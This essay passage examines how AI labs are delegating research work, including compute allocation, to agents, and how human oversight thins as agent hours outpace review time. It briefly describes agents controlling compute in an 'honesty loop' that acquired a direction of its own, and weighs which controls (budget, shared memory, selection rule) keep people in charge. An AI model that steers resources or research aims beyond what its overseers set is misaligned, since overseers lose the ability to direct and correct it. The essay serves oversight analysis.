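People still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind in October, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). That percentage doesn't measure how much they decided, because someone who designs a change and someone who adds a brief correction both count as contributing. It also covers only code changes, which are bounded jobs. A person could take part in every one of them while an agent decided which experiments should get the most computing power.

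Google DeepMind has started to delegate some decisions of that kind. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing resources for developing the next Gemini models. In the honesty loop, control over computing time gave a series of small jobs a direction of its own. A fixed allowance that agents divide among approved experiments would be much safer than one that grows with their results. Which kind of allowance agents have matters more than the share of resources they control.

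Researchers also have less and less time to review each hour of agent work. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this ratio measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. It still gives a rough idea of the supervision problem. For each eight-hour human workday, agents work nearly 25 hours. A researcher who spends a quarter of the day reviewing that work has less than five minutes for each hour of it. Other agents can do some of the checking, but then people have to decide how far to trust those agents.

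The companies have good reasons to delegate more. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced at about twice their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributes most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI's part in the research. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own, but by late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so it doesn't imply that people are no longer involved.

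OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says would work under human supervision. Unlike an intern, who can wait for a well-defined task, a researcher has to find the next task, which is much of what Ngo's overseer does. People could still control the broad aim if they set the total budget, can read and correct the shared memory, and choose the rule for which results to keep. If the automated researcher controls all three, keeping each experiment narrow will do little to limit what the whole programme pursues.
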